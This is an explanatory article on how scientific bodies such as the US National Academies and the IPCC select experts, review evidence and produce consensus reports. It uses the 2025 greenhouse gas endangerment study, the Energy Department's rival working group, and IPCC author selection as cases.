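# Formal expert assessments: how scientific bodies produce consensus statements

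## What formal expert assessments are

A formal expert assessment is a commissioned judgement by a selected group of experts on what existing research shows. Governments and health agencies ask for one when they have to act on a question that no single paper settles, even though thousands address it. The best-known producers are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the panels that write treatment guidelines for doctors. Most of them issue a consensus statement, a text that the group's members have agreed to publish as their common finding.

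A recent example comes from American climate regulation. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and in late July 2025 it moved to withdraw that determination. The National Academies responded with a "fast-track" review of the science (Bloomberg Government, *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers ‘Beyond Dispute’*, 2025). On 17 September they released a 137-page report, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), in which the committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that stronger evidence now supports it. The National Academies announced that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

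The committee's task was to review evidence gathered since 2009, and anyone with access to a good library could have read the same papers. The signature adds a judgement on the papers taken together. A study of heat deaths in one city does not address whether a federal agency was right in 2009, so somebody has to work that out from the evidence as a whole. Kowarsch (2014) argues in *What are assessments* that assessments differ from ordinary literature reviews because assessors say how much confidence each finding deserves and what it implies for the decision at hand. The signature also puts an institution's reputation behind the text. Independent committees write the reports, but the National Academies treat each one as a product of the institution and release it only after anonymous outside experts have reviewed it. This matters to readers who cannot check the science themselves and who,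 as Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) observed in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, judge credibility "by proxy" by looking at the process, the people and the organisation's record.

In July 2025, a Climate Working Group of five scientists picked by Energy Secretary Chris Wright produced a rival report that questioned the severity of global warming. On 30 January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Department of Energy had broken the 1972 law on federal advisory committees when it set up the group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Breaking that law does not make the group's scientific claims false. But both groups consisted of scientists reading published research on the same subject, so a reader who cannot follow the research has little besides the procedure to tell them apart.

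### Assessments and their neighbours

In 2007 a National Academies committee compared eight past assessments of global environmental change and defined an assessment as a collective, deliberative process that synthesises existing knowledge in response to a user's need for information. The committee added that an assessment need not produce a report, and that any report is only part of the process. Farrell, Jäger and VanDeveer's *Overview* likewise applies the word to the entire social process of organising and presenting expert knowledge for a decision.

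In a review article, one researcher or a self-selected team surveys a literature for colleagues rather than for an outside user. They choose the question themselves and answer to a journal's referees. The review may be better scholarship than many assessments, but nobody selected its authors to represent a field, and they can leave out awkward questions.

Unlike formal assessments, surveys of experts involve no deliberation. Each respondent answers alone, and the result is a distribution, such as 70% in favour and 30% against. This is useful when a decision maker wants to see how much experts disagree. However, the majority does not have to hear the minority's best argument, and the survey produces no reasoning that a third party could inspect.

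An open letter looks most like a consensus statement because it has a text and signatures, but only people who already agree with it sign. A thousand signatures therefore show that a thousand people hold the view, but not how many disagree. An assessing body picks its members before the text is written, and then has to find wording they can all accept.

### What "consensus" means

Those words may refer to quite different kinds of agreement. Strict unanimity, in which every member believes every sentence, is the most demanding kind and probably the rarest in a large group. A weaker rule requires only that nobody keeps objecting. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Processes*, a collection of studies of the IPCC's inner workings, describe how a sentence in one of its summaries is approved. The chair waits, and if no delegate asks to speak, the silence counts as assent. Delegates may stay silent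 because they are convinced, indifferent or tired.

A panel can also vote, and can decide in advance that a recommendation needs a supermajority, such as three-quarters of its members. Voting leaves a record of how many members dissented. The political scientist David Guston has argued for voting for this reason, saying that a body that hides its disagreements "beneath a cloak of consensus" is not fully democratic.

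Consensus can also mean a text that every member accepts, even if it does not exactly match what any of them believes. Comparing scientific panels with courtrooms, the National Academies described a custom in which members with views at either extreme still join in a "consensus truth" once the group has recognised the strongest evidence. Governments negotiate IPCC wording in a similar way. In 2021 Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence on human influence on the climate, but accepted it after the sentence was changed to refer to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system".

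The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whom De Pryck and Hulme cite, argues that a group can hold a belief as a group that differs from the spread of beliefs among its members. Claims of consensus can therefore coexist with open dissent. In the foreword to the IPCC's first scientific assessment, in 1990, its co-chair John Houghton claimed a high degree of consensus and in the same passage acknowledged a minority of opinions that the authors had not been able to accommodate.

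Agreement alone is poor evidence of truth, since people may agree because they trained together or defer to the same senior figure. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed conditions under which agreement does indicate knowledge: the people agreeing share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence converge, and the people come from socially diverse backgrounds. Social diversity helps rule out that a common background, rather than the evidence, produced the agreement. A body that spans many disciplines and countries will easily meet the diversity condition but will have difficulty establishing shared standards of evidence.

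### The studies that assessors read

Much of the dispute inside a panel, above all in medicine, concerns what kind of study a result came from.

A randomised trial is an experiment that randomly assigns people to treatments, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. If the treated group then does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. Trials are expensive, often too short to detect harms that develop slowly, and impossible or unethical for many questions, such as the effects of smoking for thirty years.

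An observational study compares people who had different treatments or diets that researchers did not assign. It can follow very large numbers of people for decades. Its weakness is that people who take vitamins, for example, may also smoke less and earn more, and statistical adjustment corrects only for the differences researchers measured.

In a systematic review, reviewers find, select and appraise all studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. They write down which databases they will search and which studies will qualify, which makes it harder to pick only studies that suit their conclusions. The review can still be biased if researchers never published their disappointing results.

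A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. In the simplest version, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. Suppose a large trial finds that a drug prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, with a standard error of 2, and a small trial finds that it prevents 4, with a standard error of 4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the pooled estimate is (10 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) / 0.3125 = 8.8, much closer to the large trial's result. Its standard error, about 1.8, is smaller than that of either trial. This method assumes that both trials measure the same underlying effect. If both share a bias, the pooled estimate is also biased, and its smaller standard error makes it look more precise.

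### Who produces assessments

| Body | Founded | Client | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academies | 1863, when Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences | Chiefly federal agencies and Congress; also states, foundations and companies | Consensus study reports |
| IPCC | 1988, by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme | Its member governments and the UN climate negotiations | Assessment reports, several years apart, and special reports |
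| Consensus Development Program, US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1977; closed in 2013 | Doctors, researchers, policymakers, patients | Consensus statements on disputed medical questions |
| Guideline panels | No single date; the US Preventive Services Task Force began in 1984 | Doctors and health services | Recommendations on care |
| Scientific societies | The Royal Society in 1660; the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1848 | Their own members and the public, often with no outside request | Position statements and reports |

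Scientific bodies produce many formal assessments. The National Research Council, long the operating arm of the National Academies, alone produced more than 200 assessment reports a year, according to *Experts Assessing Experts*, a Living Lab Radio interview with the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. About 6,000 volunteers work on the National Academies' projects each year.

The NIH programme is the only one on the list that has ended. When it began, few other organisations reviewed medical evidence. By the time it closed, it had issued over 160 statements, and programmes in many other countries had copied its conference format. According to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program* page, NIH retired the programme because other able bodies now do the work, including the Preventive Services Task Force and the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that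 produces systematic reviews.

The client column simplifies some cases. IPCC governments commission the reports and also approve the summaries. Scientific societies often issue statements that no one requested, and some of these are close to open letters published under the society's name. The National Academies funded their 2025 greenhouse gas report themselves, as E&E News reported in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*.

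### The steps they share

An assessment starts with defining the question. Environmental assessments usually address one of three, which the National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions* sets out: what is changing and why, what the consequences will be, and what anyone could do about it. The IPCC's three working groups roughly follow that division. Some questions go no further, because an assessment can resolve a dispute with authority only if the available knowledge supports a clear answer. The National Academies decline work when the evidence is insufficient.

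The body then selects its members, which shapes much of what follows because it determines whose reading of the literature counts. Members collect the evidence, either through a systematic search or by drawing on what they and their colleagues know. They draft the text, argue over it and revise it. Outsiders then review the draft. At the National Academies, reviewers check, among other things, that it answers the assigned question without going beyond it. Finally, the body releases the text. Bodies differ most in their rules on who sees the text before release and who may still change it.

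### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The National Academies committee of 2007 thought it nearly impossible to apply the natural test of an assessment, whether it improved a decision, because economics and politics also affect the decision and nobody can separate their effects from the report's. Scholars therefore use indirect criteria, usually those that Cash, Clark and colleagues set out in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argued that scientific information is more likely to influence action when its audience finds it credible, relevant ("salient" in their terms) and legitimate.

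Credibility means that the information appears to meet scientific standards. Relevance means that it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. Legitimacy means that the process appears fair and took account of the interests and values of those it affects. Credibility and legitimacy are easy to confuse because both concern trust. In the 2007 committee's account, scientists judge credibility as they would judge other scientific work, while stakeholders judge legitimacy as they would judge a court or a public agency. All three qualities are perceptions, so a report could score well on every one and still be wrong. Determining how often findings hold up requires separate evidence.

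Cash and colleagues argued in a 2002 working paper that each attribute has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below any one of them can fail even if it does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 fell short on relevance. It addressed questions that held little interest for its main intended audience, the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy, as participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists and perspectives it included.

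Strengthening an assessment's relevance, credibility or legitimacy often weakens one of the others. When decision makers help shape the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but the assessment is open to the charge that politics has tainted the science. Excluding them protects the science but risks producing a report nobody needs. Girod and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the IPCC's emissions scenarios, the storylines of future development used in climate models. Including a wide range of conflicting views helped the scenarios' legitimacy but left users with many complex storylines. They thought fewer and simpler ones would have been more relevant and more credible.

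The conflict can be avoided. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, federal and university scientists built it under peer review, and a district manager and a county extension agent relayed messages between the two groups. Cash and colleagues judged that the model met all three standards. Several Texas water districts had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s they were ready to restrict pumping but had no credible findings to persuade their voters.

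The framework is more useful for listing the ways an assessment can fail than for predicting whether one will succeed. The 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on hazard warnings, and researchers have since applied the three standards well outside environmental policy, for instance in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. But these case studies start from a known outcome and look back for its causes. When an audience ignores a report, an analyst can nearly always find some attribute that was too low. The working paper offers no way to measure a threshold beforehand, and it acknowledges having found no formula for the balance.

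In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) tried to describe the trade-offs as choices that practitioners would recognise. They drew on only two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all with scientists and policymakers who worked on biodiversity. Participants said that scientists must choose between advising and publishing, and that a simple message can conflict with an honest account of uncertainty. They worried that research that follows policy demand too closely misses emerging problems. They also described a trade-off between speed and quality, since a report may come too late for the decision, but releasing it too early can damage trust. The National Academies faced this trade-off in 2025 and published about seven weeks after the EPA announced its proposal.

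## How the National Academies run a consensus study

Most consensus studies begin when a sponsor, usually a federal agency, wants a question answered and will pay for the work. Staff and board members at the National Academies agree on the questions, schedule and cost with the sponsor. The questions go into a statement of task, which defines what the study committee must answer. According to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies that make up the institution, the executive committee of a governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. The task often changes during this review, and the institution occasionally turns a study down.

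Without this review, a sponsor could pay for a study worded to allow only one answer. The National Academies also commit to refusing work with a foregone conclusion and to avoiding sponsors that may look like advocates for a policy outcome. But an agency that does not want to know whether its programme works can choose not to commission a study. Once a project is under way, every sponsor must agree to substantive changes, so a committee that decides it has the wrong question cannot replace it on its own.

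One study from the 1990s is unusually well documented because it led to a lawsuit. The study revised the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, a manual that federal rules required NIH-funded institutions to follow. As Judge Silberman recounted in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997), one of the Academy's own institutes decided on the revision at a workshop in 1991, applied to the NIH for a grant and got it in 1993. Officials from the NIH and other agencies came to the committee's first meeting and suggested new issues to cover. After that they took no part, and the Academy's confidentiality rules barred committee members from discussing the manual's content with them.

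### Choosing the committee

The institute took recommendations from academics, industry scientists, toxicologists, veterinarians, Academy members and others, and picked 16 people for the *Guide*. Most of them used animals in their own research, so they knew the subject but also had a professional stake in how strict the manual would be.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) now governs these choices. Staff must consider a committee's range of expertise and perspectives, its diversity, and whether to include elected Academy members. Strong opinions do not disqualify anyone. A person with close ties to a group that has taken a firm position may serve if they remain open to changing their mind, though staff may then need to add members with contrasting views. These rules make it harder to fill a committee with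 people who share one starting assumption. However, there is no test for an open mind, and to balance the views on a question, staff must first make a scientific judgement about which views are serious enough to include.

The rule on money is firmer. Nobody may serve if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their financial interests, or those of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. The ban covers anyone who currently works for an affected company, consults for it for pay, sits on its board or acts as its expert witness. It also covers anyone whose research such a company funds, unless the company awarded the money on merit and placed no restrictions on the research or its publication. Diversified funds and assets worth less than $15,000 do not count, but income of any amount does. A member could therefore own $14,000 of shares in an affected oil company, but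 could not consult for it, even for $500.

The Academies can make an exception if they decide that a conflict is "unavoidable", meaning that they could not find anyone else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the report. The exception keeps a committee from losing knowledge it needs, but it also gives the staff a good deal of discretion, because the more narrowly they define the required expertise, the fewer alternatives they will find. In a field where most specialists work for industry, exceptions could be common enough to weaken the rule considerably. Critics have faulted some Academies panels for their industry ties.

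Intellectual commitments only require disclosure. Members must list relevant relationships and any public statements from the past five years that take a position on a central issue. They must also disclose anything else that could significantly affect public perception of the committee. The policy's example is a member of a fuel-efficiency committee whose adult daughter is vice president for engineering at a car manufacturer. A scientist who has spent a career defending a theory may therefore serve on a committee that evaluates it, as long as readers can find out about that history.

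Sponsors' employees may serve on a study committee only if they bring unique expertise, have no part in related policy decisions and would not appear to compromise its independence. Scientists at government laboratories often qualify, but senior officials in policy roles do not.

The Academies then publish the proposed members' names and short biographies and invite comments. Outsiders may know about a business tie that a nominee forgot, or notice that a discipline is missing. But the Academies decide what to do about the comments, and may collect them after appointing the members if it isn't practical to do so before.

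### Open evidence, closed argument

The public can usually attend meetings where a committee gathers information from outsiders. Written submissions go into a file that anyone can inspect, so a company cannot easily give a committee evidence that its opponents never see. These rules do not cover what members already know or what they and the staff look up themselves.

Committees deliberate in closed meetings. The public gets a brief summary of each one, including who attended, but never sees the drafts. Privacy keeps lobbyists out and lets members concede a point without press coverage. It also means outsiders cannot tell whether a dispute ended because of the evidence, a forceful chair or a deadline.

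The draft then goes to outside experts whose identities the committee does not know. They check whether it answers the statement of task, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the tone is impartial. The committee must answer their comments in writing but does not have to agree with them. Volunteer monitors decide whether the answers are adequate and may ask for more revisions, and an Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. The institution itself may also need to review some material, including titles, summaries and recommendations on budgets or legislation.

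Outside review can catch errors and overconfident claims that a like-minded group has missed. However, the reviewers do not see the final text before release, and nobody asks them to endorse it. The report still names them, which may make their support look stronger than it is. The Academies choose the committee members and the reviewers, so a bias shared across the institution could survive every stage. The review documents stay confidential even after publication, which makes such a bias hard to check for.

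Every committee member and the relevant Academies officials sign off on the final report before it goes to the sponsor and the public. The sponsor has no opportunity to suggest changes. The Academies will not withdraw or revise a report, except to make minor factual corrections soon after publication. This policy protects old findings from new political pressure, but outdated reports also stay online under the institution's name until a new study supersedes them.

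A member who cannot accept a finding can write a dissent for publication with the report. Two members of a 2002 committee on fuel-economy standards did this over its findings on road safety. There appears to be no published count of such dissents, so it is hard to say how much weight to give a report's lack of one.

### Section 15 and the laboratory animal case

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside groups that advise the US government to file a charter, announce their meetings, admit the public, keep detailed minutes and open their documents to inspection. The Act covered any committee that an agency "established or utilized", and for 25 years it was unclear whether this included the Academies' committees. A federal court held in 1975 that the Act did not cover them. In 1989, in a case about the American Bar Association's vetting of judges, the Supreme Court used them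 as its main example of what "utilized" meant.

The Animal Legal Defense Fund and two other groups relied on the 1989 opinion when they sought access to the *Guide* committee's meetings and records. The Academy answered that open meetings would inhibit candid exchange and compromise its internal review. The appeals court sided with the groups in 1997. It accepted that no agency controlled the committee but held that the Act still applied because the health department relied on the *Guide* and Congress had created the Academy to advise the government.

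The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the Academy argued in court and at a hearing that the Act would reduce its independence, partly by requiring government officials to take part in oversight. Congress accepted the argument for an exemption and passed the *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* within a week that November.

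The amendments exempted the Academy's committees from the Act, retroactive to 1972, and added Section 15. This section lets an agency use advice from a committee that the Academy created under an agreement with an agency only if no agency managed or controlled the committee and the Academy followed certain steps. The Academy must publish the proposed members' names and take comments, use its "best efforts" to avoid conflicts of interest, hold open sessions to gather evidence, summarise the closed sessions, release the final report and name the reviewers. Much of the process described above is therefore a condition of federal use as well as the Academies' own policy.

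The Academy still deliberates in private, and it decides for itself whether a committee is "fairly balanced" and whether a conflict of interest is unavoidable. The stated consequence of skipping a step is that agencies cannot use the advice. That matters to the Academy because it depends on federal clients, but it gives little recourse to an outsider whose only complaint is that a committee is lopsided.

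### How independent are the committees?

The Academies have a good claim to independence at the end of a study, when the sponsor cannot change the text, but a weaker one at the beginning. Sponsors help write the questions and pay for the answers, and the Academies depend on commissions, so they have reason to want the next one. The Academies say that their federally sponsored work will change with federal priorities, "as it has with every administration". They also want each study to have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. This makes the reports more useful, but it means that a question no powerful body wants answered is unlikely to get a study.

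The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, in *Science on Stage* (2000), raised a different objection, about what happens in the closed meetings. He compared three Academy reports on diet and health: one very influential, one largely discredited and one that the Academy cancelled before publication. He treated the reports as a kind of theatre, in which committees perform agreement for an audience and confidentiality hides the backstage arguments that might spoil the performance. In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000), a summary of the book, he added that the Academy's published descriptions of its procedures are part of the performance, since they present the closed meetings as run by disinterested people and impersonal rules.

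The Academies reply, much as they did in the *Guide* case, that members speak frankly only in private and that closed meetings keep outside influence away from the findings. *Improving Scientific Advice to Government*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, also warned that reforms meant to increase transparency and reduce bias may have weakened expert panels.

Hilgartner did not call for open meetings either. He thought that observers might just push sensitive conversations somewhere more private, and that the choice was between different ways of controlling information. His cases make it plausible that secrecy can hide serious disagreement, but three reports on one subject are too few to tell how often it does. The Academies could investigate this without opening their meetings by releasing the review comments and the committee's replies after publication. Readers would then see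 which objections a committee had rejected and why.

### The 2025 greenhouse gas study

The National Academies undertook their 2025 report on greenhouse gases without a commission and paid for it from two of the National Academy of Sciences' endowments. The EPA had published its proposal to repeal the 2009 endangerment finding on 1 August, and the study was timed to meet the 22 September deadline for comments. In the foreword, Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, noted that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to draw on advice from the Academy and from a clean-air advisory committee. The administration had disbanded that committee in January.

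The Academy used its own money for the study, so it had no sponsor, but it also chose the question and the timing itself. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation before the report came out. He called the study a "blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration", E&E News reported. Section 15 probably did not apply, since it covers committees created under an agreement with an agency. McNutt wrote that the study still followed the usual procedures on conflicts, public comment on members and peer review.

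Because the committee had only seven weeks, it gave up one safeguard and held no open discussion sessions in person. It asked for written information instead, and more than 200 people and organisations replied, pointing it to over 600 peer-reviewed articles. That much reading, along with drafting and a review by 15 outside experts, was probably feasible on this schedule only because climate scientists had already assessed much of the subject.

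Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the 16-member committee. Its members included Arthur Lee, who had retired from Chevron, and David Allen, a former consultant to oil and gas companies. One reviewer, Timothy Gallaudet, had been acting head of the US weather and ocean agency in the first Trump administration. Some authors disclosed investments in fossil fuel companies, and the report has an appendix on unavoidable conflicts of interest. If those ties influenced anyone, they would more likely have made the report favor industry, so they are weak evidence for the charge that it was anti-industry.

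The committee's charge excluded policy recommendations. It backed its verdict on the 2009 finding with five lines of evidence, which E&E News summarised in *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*: greenhouse gases are accumulating in the atmosphere; they are changing the climate; the changes harm people's health; they also damage welfare through their effects on farming, energy systems and infrastructure; and further emissions will make all of this worse. In the chapter on welfare, the committee also reported something an advocate might have left out, that technology and other changes have raised total farm output even though climate change is hurting crops and livestock.

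### The Energy Department's rival report

The Energy Department set up its Climate Working Group in March 2025, and by May the group had sent the EPA its report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The physicist Steven Koonin, who had earlier led a review of the American Physical Society's climate statement, was one of its five authors. The department did not name the report's reviewers and asked for public comments only after publishing the draft. McNutt, who expected critics to accuse the Academies of biasing their own study, told E&E News that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked his group "unilaterally, without any opportunity for comment".

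The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two advocacy organizations, sued in August 2025. The government argued that the Advisory Committee Act did not apply because the group had only reviewed the literature. On 17 September, the day the Academies released their report, Judge William Young rejected that argument. He found that the group had given advice on climate policy, and wrote that to call its work a mere review "borders on sophistry". But he would not stop the EPA from considering the group's report. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm and could challenge any final rule that relied on it.

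In January 2026 the judge ordered the department to release disputed emails and the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. On 30 January he ruled that the group had been subject to the Act. The plaintiffs had complained of biased membership, closed meetings and missing public records. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* reported that by then the government did not contest those points and argued only that they were moot because the group no longer existed. The judge therefore did not have to weigh a defence of the group's balance or its science. The Climate Litigation Database records that he considered the disclosures a sufficient remedy and dismissed the EPA from the case.

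Because of the lawsuit, anyone can now read the working group's emails, while the Academies' drafts and review files remain closed. Openness after the fact is therefore a poor way to distinguish the two reports. The difference is that before publication, outsiders could object to the Academies' proposed members and send the committee evidence, but could do neither with the department's group.

### Money and politics up to late 2026

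The Academies' financial problems began before the second Trump administration. They ran deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, as Wadman reported in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (2025). They then lost more than 50 federal contracts, cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged five programme divisions into two centres.

Spending at the National Research Council fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*. Spending on direct work, which includes committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%. The council spent 27% less from the National Science Foundation and 20% less from NASA, but 10% more from the Energy Department. The National Academy of Sciences still reported a surplus of $3.6 million, helped by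 a hiring freeze, more donations and almost four times as much income from membership dues. A spokesperson cautioned that one year's spending is a poor measure of cancelled contracts, since federal awards often last several years.

The political threat grew in July 2026, when the Academies published a report on attribution research, which estimates how much human emissions contributed to particular events or losses. Plaintiffs use this research in lawsuits against energy companies. The Bezos Earth Fund had paid part of the report's cost, and the House science committee alleged a conflict of interest because lawyers involved in climate litigation had helped set the standards the Academies used. On 19 July, President Trump accused the Academies of publishing "fraudulent, biased, and misleading" climate manuals for judges and ordered officials to review their conduct, according to the Daily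 Caller News Foundation's *'Fraudulent, Biased And Misleading'*.

The officials he addressed handle suspension and debarment, which shut an organisation out of new federal contracts and grants. Callen and Robbins (2026), in *Trump Debarment Threat Calls For Targeted Defense Plan*, warned that the order could have real consequences. Trump and other Republicans also proposed ending the Academies' federal funding. The study process prevents sponsors from changing a report's text, but none of its safeguards prevents the government, the Academies' main client, from punishing them financially for publishing it.

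In August the Academies hired a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Randy Schekman, who chairs one of their current studies, told Zhang that the leadership had tried to keep a low profile to avoid provoking the administration, and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks on science".

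## How the IPCC chooses authors and drafts a report

The National Academies' greenhouse gas committee had 16 members and seven weeks. The IPCC has appointed 664 volunteer authors and editors for its Seventh Assessment Report, and the cycle that began in 2023 should run until about 2029. Governments nominate authors and comment on drafts, which gives them a larger role than the Academies' sponsors have.

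Three working groups write the assessment. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people might adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to limit warming. A shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings. The division keeps the task manageable, but *Inside the IPCC*, by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, argues that it also assumes that physical scientists define the problem and social scientists then add the human consequences and remedies. The researchers attended twelve author meetings during the Sixth Assessment and conducted over 200 interviews, and they found the boundary much less clear in practice. For example, a remedy may be technically possible but politically unachievable.

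### The outline

Each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts and government officials draft an outline. The Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect to lead the assessment, chooses who attends. The member governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to produce the report and, if so, agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. They agreed on the outlines for the three Seventh Assessment reports in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025.

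Governments sometimes use this stage to keep subjects out. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's edited volume on the IPCC, describes oil-producing countries opposing the term "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of warming. Deleting a heading may make a subject easier to neglect, but it does not determine what authors will find, because the outline leaves them a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic.

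Governments also request topics on which little research exists, such as the cost of adaptation. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of IPCC procedures by an organisation of national science academies, warned that scientists should not feel obliged to assess a subject that lacks reliable information. It also found that fixing the outline so early made it hard to include new science, and recommended letting authors adjust the outline without waiting for another full meeting of governments.

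### Who becomes an author

Scientists usually apply through a national "focal point", often the environment ministry or the weather service, which forwards some of the names to the IPCC. Observer organisations, which include UN bodies and non-governmental groups, can also nominate people. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the Bureau members of each working group select the authors and may add experts whose publications they know. An unhelpful government can therefore make it harder for a scientist to take part but has no formal veto.

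The authors have different jobs:

- Lead authors write and revise assigned sections of a chapter.
- Coordinating lead authors do the same and take overall responsibility for the chapter.
- Contributing authors supply text, graphs or data on particular points, which the lead authors may edit or merge.
- Review editors write none of the chapter. They oversee how its authors respond to outside comments.

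The official totals leave out contributing authors, who can outnumber everyone else. Hicks and Ward reported 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 Working Group I report.

When selecting a team, the Bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, regional representation, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. A team should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. The procedures do not rank these aims, so the Bureau must decide what to do if, for example, the most accomplished candidates all come from one region. It must report to governments on how far it met the criteria.

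For the Seventh Assessment, the IPCC (2025) received 3,771 nominations and chose about 18% of the nominees.

| | Sixth Assessment | Seventh Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People appointed | 721 | 664 |
| Countries | Over 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

The regional share depends on whether authors are counted by citizenship or by institution. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that half the authors were citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% worked at institutions there. It defines the global south as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, most of Oceania, and Asia except Japan. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 were citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. A Kenyan scientist in London may know Kenya well, but appointing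 her does little to bring researchers who work in Kenya into the process.

Even the 42% was a record for a full assessment. The first report, in 1990, had around 100 authors, of whom fewer than 20% came from southern institutions and fewer than 10% were women, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Being an author does not guarantee equal influence, though. O'Reilly and colleagues report that authors' experiences of the process varied greatly by gender, region and career stage.

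National politics also affects who takes part. In February 2025, President Trump ordered scientists at the US weather and ocean agency to stop working on the assessment, which disrupted the usual American nominations. The agency had eight authors in the Sixth Assessment and has one in the Seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. American institutions still supplied 55 authors, down from 74 but more than any country except Britain.

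### Does regional balance improve the findings?

The IPCC (2024) says it mixes authors from different regions to avoid bias towards one country's perspective and to avoid overlooking questions that matter in particular places. Both reasons concern the report's quality as well as its reception. Local researchers may know of a drought study or an agency's records that a team elsewhere would miss. Mixed teams also come closer to Miller's condition of social diversity.

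But the IPCC applied this idea in its 2007 report in a way that undercut it. The report as a whole had authors from many regions, but the chapters on individual regions had few lead authors from outside them. Of the seven regional chapters that the InterAcademy Council examined, five had at most one contributing author from outside the region. Some scientists complained that this excluded leading experts who lived elsewhere. Scientists from developing countries also complained that their own governments did not always nominate the best people, either because officials did not know them or because politics counted for more than qualifications.

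Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would compare the errors and omissions in chapters by teams of different composition, after allowing for the difficulty of the subject. The case that balance helps acceptance is stronger, since participants from developing countries openly objected to their small role in the early IPCC. For accuracy, the best-supported claim is only that regional knowledge helps with coverage, provided that the chapter also has the specialists it needs, wherever they live.

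New authors also cannot fully make up for missing research. The InterAcademy Council noted that expertise in the subjects of all three working groups was concentrated in developed countries. If few people have studied flooding in a city, adding an author who lives there will not fill that gap. In a 2026 dispute over the Seventh Assessment's publication dates, about a dozen developing countries and Russia said research from the global south needed more time, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*.

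### From first draft to final draft

Lead authors write the first draft from published research and from material that other experts send them. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports by governments, companies and other organisations if they check the quality. Newspapers are generally not acceptable as scientific sources, and blogs never are. Authors who use a source in a language other than English must supply an English summary, which makes these sources somewhat more work to include.

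The working groups differ greatly in how much they rely on peer-reviewed articles. Bjurström and Polk's analysis of 14,000 references in the 2001 assessment, cited by the InterAcademy Council, found that such articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I, 59% in Working Group II and 36% in Working Group III. A ban on other sources would have removed useful evidence from farmers' cooperatives, energy agencies and industry. But when authors use these sources, they must do checks that journal referees would otherwise have done.

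Outside experts usually have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, which governments receive for information. The authors revise it, and governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to review the second draft. Each government must combine its comments into one submission. The authors use both sets of comments to prepare the final draft. They must describe competing views that have significant scientific support, even if the team cannot reconcile them with its main conclusion.

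The first draft of the 2007 Working Group II report received 22,205 expert comments. The second draft received 10,826 from experts and 4,047 from governments, bringing the total to more than 1,800 per chapter. The three working groups together received more than 90,000 comments. Some governments had shared the second draft with anyone interested, which brought more scrutiny but left authors less time for each objection.

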